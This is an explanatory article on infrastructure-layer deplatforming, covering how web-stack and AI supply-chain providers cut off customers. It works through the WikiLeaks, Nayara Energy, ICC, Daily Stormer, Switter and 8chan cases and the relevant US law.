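# Infrastructure-layer deplatforming: when cloud, hosting, network and AI providers cut off a customer

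## The companies a website or AI product depends on, and what each can switch off

Infrastructure-layer deplatforming happens when a company withdraws a service that a website or AI product needs to run, because of what the customer or the customer's users say or do. The company is an infrastructure provider, such as a web host or a seller of computing power, which the end user usually never sees. This differs from the more familiar case of a social network deleting a post or banning an account. The neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer lost infrastructure services in 2017, as did the message board 8chan in 2019 and the social network Parler in 2021. In 2025 and 2026, suppliers also cut off or restricted AI developers and military customers.

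Engineers use the term "stack" for the layers of services beneath a website or product, because each layer depends on those below it. When a provider withdraws a service, the harm depends on what stops working and how soon the customer can buy a replacement elsewhere. Both vary considerably between layers.

### From a reader to a web page

When a reader opens a page on a small discussion forum, her request goes first to her internet access provider, such as Comcast or AT&T. The access provider has no contract with the forum, but it can refuse to carry its subscribers' requests. *Widening the Lens on Content Moderation* (Ruddock and Sherman, 2021) describes how access providers in New Zealand and Australia blocked 8chan after footage of the Christchurch mosque shootings spread there in March 2019. Such a block leaves the site online for everyone else, and a blocked reader can get around it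 with a virtual private network, which disguises her location. The forum can't get around the block by changing its own suppliers. The reader would have to change her access provider, and in much of the world she has no second one to choose, according to Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content*, a statement by a coalition of civil-liberties groups.

Next her browser has to turn the forum's name into a numerical address. It uses the domain name system, which several companies help run. A resolver, which her access provider runs by default, looks the address up. Another company publishes the forum's entry for the resolver to find. A registrar such as GoDaddy sold the forum its name, and a registry such as Verisign runs everything that ends in .com. A reader can switch to another resolver by changing a setting on her device. Losing the registrar is worse,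 because the name stops working even though every file is still on the server. The operator can look for another registrar or start again under a new name, as 8chan did when it came back as 8kun.top, but under a new name the old links break and some readers never learn the new address. There are many registrars, but their contracts are similar. *Hidden Censors* (Mitchell, 2018), a Stanford student paper, cites a survey in which 57% of domain names were with registrars whose terms included a morality clause, and another 18% were with registrars that had kept a similar discretion to terminate.

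The address that comes back often belongs to a reverse proxy rather than the forum's own server. A reverse proxy, such as Cloudflare's, is a network that sits between a site and its visitors. It keeps copies of pages close to readers so they load faster, and it absorbs distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a site with traffic from many machines until it stops responding. Each machine may send no more traffic than an ordinary visitor, so the target struggles to block the attackers without also blocking readers. The attacks are also cheap to buy; Mitchell mentions a service, closed by British and American authorities in 2018, that sold them for as little as $14.99.

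If a reverse proxy company drops a forum, the forum's files stay on its server, but pages load more slowly and the server is exposed to attack. In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* (2017), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that attacks had grown so large that any site that upset someone would go down without a network like Cloudflare's in front of it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was less alarmed after Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. It argued that DDoS protection isn't what puts a site online, and that people with the right skills can build a substitute, as Kiwi Farms did from free software. A site with a good engineer may well recover, but EFF adds that sites run by marginalised groups, or from outside rich countries, seldom have the same alternatives.

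The request crosses other companies' networks between the proxy and the forum's server. Transit providers carry traffic between networks for a fee. The largest, called Tier 1, exchange traffic with one another for free and reach the whole internet without buying transit. Regional networks pay them to reach part of the internet, and the smallest networks pay to reach all of it. The forum rarely deals with a transit provider, but its host usually does. If a host lost its only transit provider, it would lose the route for every site it carries.

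That gives transit providers influence over sites they have never heard of. CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?* (2021), by an analyst at the research firm Gartner who once ran an access provider's abuse department, explains how. Transit contracts normally include an acceptable use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the service. They also require the buyer to enforce a compatible policy on its own customers, who must do the same with theirs. A host could buy transit elsewhere, but other providers have much the same rules. Based on long experience rather than a count of cases, the analyst thinks a customer can escape these rules only by leaving the normal supply chain altogether, for example by using Russian networks.

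The last company is the host, which stores the forum's files and runs its software. If the host withdraws, the site is offline until someone sets it up elsewhere. A small forum with a recent backup can move to any host that will accept it. A large social network is harder to move because it has far more data and may have built its software around one cloud company's tools. Both still need a willing host, and CloudPundit says that using several clouds doesn't protect a customer whose conduct breaks the rules they all share.

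A site also depends on suppliers outside this route. Certificate authorities vouch for its identity, payment processors handle its payments, and app stores distribute its phone app. A site that loses its payment processor can stay reachable but may run out of money.

### Why lower layers have blunter tools

A social network stores each post separately, so it can delete one and leave the rest. The companies beneath it serve the site as a whole. Protect the Stack points out that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest seller of cloud hosting, can deny service only to a site or an account. A registrar can only suspend the domain name, which takes down every page. Justin Paine of Cloudflare wrote in *Out of the Clouds and into the weeds* in 2019 that the company could remove its reverse proxy's protection from a domain or subdomain but not from a single page, so removing it over one user's upload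 might expose everyone else's to attack. Prince and Starzak explain in *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach* that the company can usually confine a court-ordered restriction on its security services to one country, while a restriction on its domain name services takes effect worldwide.

The pattern has exceptions, some of which the same companies describe. Cloudflare puts a warning in front of a single page when someone has hacked a site to steal passwords. Access providers can inspect traffic and filter it for particular words or images. A host can also tell the customer to remove one post or lose the service. If the customer complies, only that post comes down, but if the customer refuses, the host's next step is to cut off the whole service.

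Infrastructure providers also have a harder time telling readers about a removal. A platform can leave a message in place of a deleted post, but readers who find a dead link can't easily tell whether the owner closed the site or a company they have never dealt with shut it off.

### The AI supply chain

An AI product has a shorter stack. *AI Neutrality*, a Vanderbilt University policy proposal (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), divides it into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When a lawyer asks a contract-review application about a clause, the firm behind the application probably sends her question to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than to a model it trained itself. It does this through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software use the provider's model. The model provider runs the model on computers it owns or rents from a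 compute provider, and those computers run on chips from a maker such as Nvidia.

If the application's maker closes a lawyer's account, she loses one tool. If the model provider cuts off the maker, every lawyer using the application loses it at once, unless the maker built it to switch between models. Some makers do this, but others build on a single model, and there are few substitutes. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025. The other option is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing service. The developer cannot cut off access to a downloaded model, although some licences restrict use, and the customer still needs computers to run it.

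A compute provider can therefore stop more than a model provider can. When it closes an account, the customer's training runs and models on its machines stop, including open-weight models. It can also take milder steps, such as shutting down one job or reducing the customer's share of machines. A chip maker sells goods, not a continuing service, so refusing to sell limits what a customer can build next but ordinarily leaves installed chips working. That would change if enforcement mechanisms were built into the hardware, as researchers have proposed.

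### What AI suppliers can see

To cut off customers for misuse, a supplier has to find out about it, and compute providers differ sharply from model providers in their ability to do so. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and privacy policies to classify what compute providers know.

| Information | Does the compute provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
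|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, internet addresses | Yes | Often, by giving false details |
| Hardware ordered and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data | No, by design | Does not arise |

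A provider can probably use such readings to tell a large training run from a model that is answering users, and to estimate how much computing each consumed. In one set of experiments, software sorted AI jobs by type of model with 95% accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, and Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an unsolved question whether these data could reveal that a running model is taking part in a cyberattack. So a compute provider can easily close an account, but as of 2024 it could not single out one model inside the account without looking at the customer's code or data. In most cases it presumably has to act on complaints, news reports or a government's tip.

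A model provider handles the text itself, because each prompt and each answer passes through its machines. By default OpenAI keeps both for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but it offers some approved customers an exemption called zero data retention. Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models in June 2026, saying that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, health companies and law firms found the models unusable on those terms. The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention was still the default in November 2026 under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, including for customers who buy the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Eligible customers had a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduced a system that stores the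 monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar design, in which software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, so a business could lose access over text that nobody at OpenAI has read. The customer sees the full alert and may share the content if it wants to appeal.

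Because model providers can see the text their models process, they can also intervene more selectively than web hosts, much as social networks can. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, allows the company to block or modify individual outputs as well as throttle, suspend or terminate access.

### How acceptable use policies work in practice

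Acceptable use policies grew out of the fight against junk email in the mid-1990s. Access providers found that spammers hurt their business, so they wrote contracts that let them disconnect spammers. Their lawyers also added bans on harassment, illegal activity and much else. The policies often forbid lawful conduct, such as gambling, and the provider can usually change them without notice.

According to CloudPundit, enforcement depends heavily on the customer's type of contract. Small customers click to accept standard terms. The provider knows little about them, may suspect fraud from the start, and often suspends them automatically with little explanation. Suspension stops the service but, unlike termination, leaves the contract in force. Large customers negotiate their contracts. They seldom get an exemption from the acceptable use policy, but they can get a written interpretation of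 an ambiguous clause, and they get time to fix a breach. In 2021, AWS's standard negotiated agreement gave customers a "cure period" of 30 days to do so, while its click-through agreement gave none.

Providers usually start by sending a large customer a notice that names the violation, sometimes with an offer of technical help, because they assume the breach was an accident, such as a hacked server. AWS normally acts only against the machines involved. Repeated breaches lead to suspension and then termination, and a customer that fixes a breach but cannot show a plan for preventing another still risks being cut off. Providers rarely publicise any of this, so outsiders cannot tell how often it happens. The famous cases, in which a provider drops a customer amid public outrage, are a small and unrepresentative sample of a routine business process.

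### The legal starting point in the United States

The First Amendment restrains government, not private companies, so a host does not violate it by dropping a customer for his opinions, though the answer may differ if officials coerced the host. Companies also have First Amendment rights, including some freedom to choose what speech they carry.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post. It also protects them when they remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable, even if the material is lawful. It does not limit federal criminal law or copyright law. The contract matters at least as much in practice, since many providers reserve the right to terminate service at their sole discretion. A customer who sues usually has to show that the provider broke its own agreement or another law, such as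 competition law.

A common carrier is legally required to serve all comers on reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, as railways and telephone companies have been. Web hosts, reverse proxies and model providers have no such general duty. In 2022, Prince and Starzak compared Cloudflare's security services to a telephone line and wrote that a phone company does not disconnect people for saying awful things. But Cloudflare was free to change its policy, whereas the phone company has a legal duty to keep the line open.

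## WikiLeaks, Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court: cut-offs under government pressure

An infrastructure provider may drop a customer because a government has made it illegal to serve them, as the United States does when it places someone under sanctions. It may also do so because an official with no power to order the cut-off asked for it, or because its own lawyers decided, without any government request, that the customer had become too risky to keep. These cases look much the same from outside, because the service stops and the company says little, but the customer's options differ. The customer can challenge a legal order in court, and in the United States may be able to sue an official who coerced the provider. If the company was merely cautious, the customer has little recourse beyond its contract.

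### WikiLeaks loses Amazon, its domain name service and its donations

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, began releasing about 250,000 American diplomatic cables alongside several newspapers. A DDoS attack soon took the site offline at its main host. WikiLeaks moved to AWS, which could absorb large attacks, and this worked for a couple of days. *Amazon's Wikileaks takedown* (2010), a post on a Harvard blog, calls the move the textbook response to such an attack.

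Then the staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon. According to CRN's *Amazon*, a trade-press report, they asked the company to cut its ties with WikiLeaks. The Associated Press, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported only that congressional staff had started asking about the relationship. Amazon removed the site on 1 December. Lieberman took credit and, as quoted in an opinion piece in The Hindu, said he would ask what Amazon "and other web service providers will do in the future" to keep stolen classified material off their services.

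Amazon denied that it had removed WikiLeaks because of a government inquiry or the DDoS attacks, which it said it had fought off. Its statement, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010), instead cited its contract, which required customers to own or control all the rights to their content and barred content that would injure anyone. Amazon said WikiLeaks did not control the rights to classified cables and was putting human rights workers in danger. WikiLeaks accused the company of lying, according to *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

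The argument about rights is weak. American copyright law does not protect the federal government's own writings, and Amazon's reading would bar any newspaper from keeping a leaked document on AWS. The argument about injury is more serious, because the cables named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. But both objections applied from the moment WikiLeaks became a customer. AWS didn't screen new customers, so the call from Lieberman's office may only have brought WikiLeaks to the attention of senior people. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether they would have kept WikiLeaks if a journalist had called instead.

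Other suppliers gave different reasons. Tableau, a software company that hosted charts of the cables, said it had removed them in response to Lieberman's public call for companies to drop WikiLeaks. EveryDNS, which ran the domain name service for wikileaks.org, withdrew because the attacks on WikiLeaks threatened its other customers. PayPal stopped processing donations and cited a letter in which the State Department had told WikiLeaks that its possession of the cables was illegal, a claim no court had tested. PayPal said no government agency had contacted it directly. Visa, Mastercard, Bank of America and Western Union also blocked donations. WikiLeaks lost these suppliers within about three weeks.

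WikiLeaks kept the cables online by moving to a Swedish host and the Swiss domain wikileaks.ch, while volunteers copied the site to hundreds of other addresses. The lost revenue was harder to replace. WikiLeaks began taking Bitcoin in June 2011, but that October its founder, Julian Assange, said the payment blockade had destroyed 95% of its revenue, and the group suspended publishing to raise funds. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ruled that Visa's local partner had broken its contract with the company that collected the donations, and ordered the partner to process them again.

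### Microsoft suspends Nayara Energy and restores it within days

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity, according to S&P Global. Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of a package aimed at Russia. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended Nayara's email, Teams accounts and other services. Nayara said it could not access its own data and complained that the decision rested "solely on Microsoft's unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions (WorldECR, *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension*, 2025).

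Nayara went to the Delhi High Court under India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which allows a judge to protect one side of a contract dispute while arbitration is pending. The court issued notice of the petition on Monday 28 July. Rediff (2025) reports that Microsoft restored all services at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate grievance was over, told Microsoft to address any further concerns, and left Nayara free to return to court. Nayara called this a ruling in its favour, but the judge did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service.

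EU sanctions bind European companies and anyone doing business in the EU, so they do not automatically bind an American company serving an Indian one in India. But Microsoft has large European subsidiaries, and its lawyers may have feared that some part of the service ran through them. The sanctions were still in force when Microsoft restored the service, which suggests that they had never clearly required the suspension. Alternatively, European officials may have reassured Microsoft in the meantime. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* quotes Microsoft as saying it was in discussions with the EU. In either case, caution about an unclear rule explains the episode better than a direct order.

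The refinery cut production that month. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts, not to the loss of software. The shipowners were also reacting to the sanctions, and a court order against Microsoft would not have brought them back.

### The prosecutor's email account

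The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. On 6 February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions over the court's attempts to investigate Americans and citizens of allied countries, including Israel, and the government put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, but not yet the court itself, on the sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to a listed person. The maximum criminal penalty for doing so is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million, according to the Justice Info article *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

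In May the Associated Press reporter Molly Quell, citing court staff, wrote in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) answered that it had been in touch with the court "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the ICC. It did not say who had disconnected him. The two accounts are compatible, since one official could lose his mailbox while the rest of the court kept its service.

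In February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs that terminating the account was the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's", and that the court can switch its own users on and off (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised for an "inaccuracy" in his testimony and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a summary of The Register's reporting in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. That makes Quell's account considerably more credible. Whoever disabled the account, it was disabled because of a legal order, and Microsoft would probably have needed a government licence to keep serving Khan.

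The court had already begun to leave Microsoft, confirming on 31 October 2025 that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a set of open-source programs from a German public company. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, as Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reports from the Financial Times. It had also paid staff months in advance in case the sanctions disrupted payroll. However, office software is easier to replace than the cloud software its prosecutors use to store and review evidence. The court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for that software in 2022 with Relativity, a Chicago company.

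### Sanctions on the whole court, with an exception for software

On 9 October 2026 the United States put the ICC itself on its sanctions list. OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026), the notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, came with four general licences, which permit dealings the sanctions would otherwise forbid. The broadest covers salaries, rent and most existing contracts, and expires on 7 April 2027. Another covers internet services, business software, cybersecurity, data storage and related cloud services. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* notes that this licence has no stated end date, but that none of the four covers judges, prosecutors or organisations sanctioned separately.

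An American cloud company can therefore keep the court as a customer but must refuse its listed prosecutor. Peter Harrell, a Georgetown sanctions scholar quoted in Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*, thinks Washington made the exception to avoid helping Europeans who want to stop buying American technology. If he is right, the court is keeping its software partly because American companies would lose customers if it were cut off. The government can still withdraw the licence. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) calls the six-month permission for other dealings an ultimatum to the court's member states, which began meeting in The Hague on 30 November to discuss a response. Diplomats expected them to choose who would lead any talks with Washington but not to agree on reforms, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US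 sanctions* (2026).

Some suppliers act before they have clear instructions. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud and email company, declined new contracts with the court before the October sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). That report is weak evidence, because the Russian trade site was relaying an unnamed diplomat's remarks to TASS, a Russian state news agency. But the worry it describes is reasonable, since the United States can also sanction foreign companies that give technological support to a listed person, and a small firm that guesses wrong could lose its banking services.

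Something similar happened to Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists. In August 2026 the US State Department declared it a terrorist organisation, which Italy had not done. Cybernews reports that the collective promptly lost its PayPal account, its domain name and its account at an Italian bank. PayPal had to comply because it is an American company, but the Italian bank probably had a choice. Days later the collective announced that it would close because its work might expose people close to it to legal and financial trouble.

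### What officials may not do: NRA v. Vullo

In the United States, the First Amendment limits informal government pressure as well as formal orders. The Supreme Court restated this rule in May 2024 in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with such groups.

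The justices held unanimously that the NRA had a plausible case. An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten them with government action to punish or suppress the speaker's views. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by looking at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Vullo could investigate and fine the insurers, so an offer of leniency clearly implied a threat. In 2025, however, an appeals court dismissed the claims against her because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

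### Why such pressure is hard to challenge: Murthy v. Missouri

A month after *Vullo*, the Court decided *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users said that the White House, the FBI and other agencies had pushed platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, and they sought an injunction to stop it. The Court voted six to three to reverse a ruling that had granted them a preliminary injunction. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone.

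The problem was standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury which the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts, and had begun doing so before many of the contacts. Each plaintiff therefore had to link a specific restriction to one official's pressure on one platform. Because they sought an injunction, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again soon. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff, who ran health groups on Facebook, had standing. He warned that officials would learn from the ruling to apply pressure subtly.

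A formal order is easier to challenge in court than informal pressure, because there is a written record of who issued it and what it does. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine blocked the government from enforcing the ICC sanctions order against two American human rights advocates who wanted to keep working with the ICC's prosecutors.

### Would either case have helped WikiLeaks?

WikiLeaks would have had a stronger case on causation than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because Lieberman's staff asked Amazon specifically about WikiLeaks and Amazon removed it almost immediately. But Amazon denied any connection and cited its own rules, and a court could easily have accepted that a company under heavy attack because of a notorious new customer had its own reasons for removing it. A claim over the removal of the Tableau charts would have been stronger, since Tableau gave the senator's call as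 its reason.

Even if WikiLeaks had proved that government pressure caused the cut-offs, it would also have had to show that officials threatened the companies. The Cato Institute argued in 2021 that officials' pressure on WikiLeaks' suppliers probably violated the First Amendment, but that looks too confident under the test in *Vullo*. Lieberman could hold hearings and propose laws, but he could not fine Amazon or offer it leniency, and no public account describes his staff mentioning consequences. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised Amazon for promoting a book with false claims about Covid-19. The judges found that the letter was persuasion rather than coercion, partly because a single senator had no power to punish Amazon. The State Department's letter was more threatening because the government could prosecute, but the department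 had sent it to WikiLeaks, not to PayPal.

WikiLeaks would also have struggled to obtain a useful remedy. The statute that let the NRA seek damages from Vullo covers state officials, not senators, and the Supreme Court has refused to allow comparable First Amendment damages claims against federal officers. As a foreign publisher, WikiLeaks might have had to prove that it had First Amendment rights. An injunction would have required Lieberman to stop threatening Amazon, but it would not have required Amazon to host WikiLeaks again.

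## Cloudflare drops the Daily Stormer and 8chan

Cloudflare dropped the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer in August 2017 and the message board 8chan in August 2019. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained both decisions in public posts that give an unusually frank account of how a provider decides when the law leaves the choice to it. He cited neither a legal order nor a request from an official, and he argued both times that a company like his should not be making such decisions.

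### Four days in August 2017

On Saturday 12 August 2017 a man drove his car into people protesting a far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. The Daily Stormer had promoted the rally, and its founder, Andrew Anglin, published an article mocking Heyer. Amy Siskind, a women's rights advocate, asked GoDaddy, the site's registrar, to ban it. More than 6,500 people shared her message on Twitter, according to Wyoming Public Media (2017), and late on Sunday GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to move its domain name to another registrar.

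On Monday the site moved its domain registration to Google, which cancelled it the same day. Both companies cited terms forbidding customers to incite violence, according to Reuters' *Neo-Nazi Group Moves to ‘Dark Web’ After Website Goes Down* (2017). On Tuesday a third registrar, Tucows, cancelled within hours, and the site moved to the dark web, which is reachable only with special software such as Tor. It also appeared briefly on the open web that week at a Russian address, as Kestenbaum reported in *Neo-Nazi Daily Stormer Is Back Online*.

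Cloudflare stopped routing the site's traffic through its reverse proxy and answering domain name lookups for it on Wednesday 16 August, after the registrars had acted. Attackers knocked the site offline as soon as Cloudflare's protection ended, according to Business Insider's *Cloudflare CEO*.

### The reasons Prince gave

Prince first explained himself in an email to staff, which the technology site Gizmodo published in full. He called the decision "arbitrary" and wrote that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to remove the site because its operators were "assholes". The day before, he had discussed a different course with his senior team. He could overrule it because he ran the company, but he wrote that "no one should have that power." He told Gizmodo that Cloudflare's general policy had not changed.

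In the public post that followed, Prince named a more specific trigger, which was a claim by the team behind the Daily Stormer that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. He felt the company could not stay neutral after that. He also wanted a public debate about who should police content, and thought he couldn't have one while people were calling Cloudflare's staff Nazis.

These explanations are compatible, but neither is about harm to anyone outside Cloudflare. The Daily Stormer had published similar material since 2013, and it might have kept its protection if it had said nothing about Cloudflare. The contract allowed Cloudflare to terminate anyone at its sole discretion, and did not tell customers that boasts about Cloudflare could end their service. Prince said the boasts had appeared on the site's message boards. An open rule against them would be a bad one, because anyone who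 wanted a forum taken down could post such a boast there.

New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017) notes that few people disputed Prince's description of the Daily Stormer's operators, but that there was disagreement over whether it was a good enough reason to remove them.

### Due process, and the hackers who wanted Cloudflare out of the way

Prince thought due process was a better guide than freedom of speech. He favours strong protection for speech, but he called it a very American idea, whereas almost every society accepts some form of due process. He defined due process as being able to know the rules of a system you take part in, which requires decisions to be public and not arbitrary. In his view, legislators, courts and police have the legitimacy and predictability to restrict content that companies lack, so Cloudflare's policy had been to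 follow the law wherever it operated.

Prince's own decision was public but, as he admitted, arbitrary. The principle is also incomplete, because due process concerns how people make and apply a rule more than whether the rule is good. A government that publishes its censorship laws and enforces them predictably would satisfy his definition. He could reply that such a government lacks political legitimacy, but then Cloudflare would have to judge which governments are legitimate, which is hardly easier than judging websites.

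He also argued that if Cloudflare steps aside whenever it dislikes a customer, whoever controls enough hacked machines decides whether that customer can publish, because attackers can take down almost any unprotected site. The first requests to drop the Daily Stormer had come from hackers, who wrote, "Get out of the way so we can DDoS this site off the Internet." The attack that followed Cloudflare's withdrawal supports his argument.

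Prince also expected governments to notice, and thought it would be a little harder to refuse the next one that wanted a site taken offline. Since 2013 Cloudflare's transparency reports had listed four things the company had never done, including removing a customer or content because of political pressure. Companies publish such statements, known as warrant canaries, so that the public will notice if one disappears. Prince believed the list had helped Cloudflare resist governments, and he now expected a long internal debate over whether to delete the line about political pressure.

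### The Daily Stormer looks for new suppliers

Within days, the Daily Stormer replaced Cloudflare with BitMitigate, a start-up whose 19-year-old founder, Nick Lim, offered it free protection, partly to publicise his business. That counts against Prince's suggestion that only a company with a giant network could keep a hated site online. But the replacement was clearly worse. *Daily Stormer Website Goes Dark Amid Chaos* (2019), by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil-rights group that tracks extremists, describes outages lasting hours or days. In March 2019, Anglin himself wrote that the site was down for about 90% of the world.

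The Daily Stormer had more trouble finding a stable domain name than finding attack protection. By February 2018 it had used at least a dozen addresses, including some in the domains of Russia, Albania, Austria, Iceland and Hong Kong. The Forward's *Neo-Nazi Website Daily Stormer Hosted On Majority-Black Caribbean Island* records another, in Anguilla. Registrars and registries removed the site for different reasons. Namecheap's chief executive thought it had crossed from protected speech into incitement. Austria's registry acted after local politicians complained. Iceland's acted because Anglin refused to disclose his address, which it required of every customer.

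In late August 2017, the Daily Stormer signed up with the web host DreamHost through the company's automated system. Hackers attacked, causing intermittent outages for all of DreamHost's sites. Within hours DreamHost cancelled the account for breaking its terms. A host in that position has a strong commercial reason to drop the target, whatever it thinks about free speech. This makes Prince's worry about vigilantes more serious, because attackers can get a site removed by disrupting the host's other customers.

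### Switter and the fear of liability

On 18 April 2018, eight months after dropping the Daily Stormer, Cloudflare withdrew its services from Switter, a social network for sex workers, although it had not condemned the site. Assembly Four, an organisation in Melbourne, had launched Switter that March, and the network had 26,000 profiles by 11 April. Congress had just passed a pair of bills known as FOSTA and SESTA, which narrowed Section 230's protection and exposed online services to new liability for users' posts connected with sex trafficking and prostitution.

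Cloudflare told reporters that the decision was related to its attempts to understand the new law, which it called very bad and a dangerous precedent. Legal risk explains this decision much better than disgust. Like Microsoft with Nayara Energy, Cloudflare seems to have protected itself against the worst reading of an unclear rule.

The Switter case is awkward for Prince's theory because it formally followed the process he wanted. An elected legislature made the rule in public, and Cloudflare adjusted to it. Yet no court found that Switter had broken the law, and no prosecutor had to make a case. A law that makes suppliers liable but leaves its limits vague gives them reason to drop lawful customers too, and those customers get less of a hearing than a defendant would.

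Switter evidently survived the loss of Cloudflare better than the Daily Stormer did. It moved to another provider and kept growing, to 100,000 users by June and about 435,000 by the time it closed in March 2022. Its owners cited new Australian online safety legislation as part of the reason for closing.

### 8chan and "lawless by design"

On 3 August 2019 a gunman attacked a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, killing 20 people by the count at the time. He appears to have posted a manifesto on 8chan just beforehand. Something similar had happened before the Christchurch mosque shootings that March, and the suspect in an April shooting at a synagogue in Poway, California, had also posted a hate-filled letter on the site. On the day of the El Paso attack, Prince defended keeping 8chan as a customer. The next day, as press attention grew, he gave notice that Cloudflare would stop serving the site at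 midnight.

Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that Cloudflare reluctantly tolerates content it finds reprehensible, but not platforms that have been shown to directly inspire tragic events and are "lawless by design". He acknowledged that 8chan might not have broken the letter of the law by refusing to moderate its users, but said it revelled in violating its spirit.

He now framed his concern as the rule of law, which requires policies to be transparent and consistent. He denied that the First Amendment explained Cloudflare's reluctance, and noted that more than half of the company's revenue came from outside the United States. He thought Cloudflare lacked the legitimacy to rule on what people may publish, because it was not a government and success in business gave it no such authority.

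The post goes further than the 2017 one in explaining when a provider low in the stack might act anyway. Prince approved of Europe's approach, which puts heavier duties on companies that organise and promote content, such as Facebook, than on mere conduits such as Cloudflare. Users can't see a conduit, so he thought it could not apply content rules transparently. But this approach depends on platforms moderating their content. If a platform is built to avoid moderation, nobody above the conduit enforces rules, and Prince suggested that the law might then need to move enforcement further down the stack.

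That is a better argument than any he offered in 2017. It is based on harm to the public, and it explains why Cloudflare might drop 8chan while keeping a large social network that also carries extremist posts but removes many of them.

### Could Cloudflare apply the test consistently?

8chan had one sitewide rule, which banned content illegal in the United States. Cloudflare's own stated policy of following the law was similar, so having a minimal rule can't be what made 8chan "lawless". Prince presumably meant that the site did little to enforce even that rule, or to discourage violence the rule didn't cover. There was evidence of this long before the shootings. Google had removed 8chan from its search results in 2015 over suspected child abuse content, so if the site's design was the problem, Cloudflare had four years' warning.

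The requirement that a platform inspire tragic events has a different weakness, because a provider can only apply it after people have died. Prince did not say how many attacks are enough. Cloudflare kept 8chan after Christchurch and Poway. Between 3 August, when Prince defended serving the board, and 4 August, when he stopped, the attention on it changed but its design did not.

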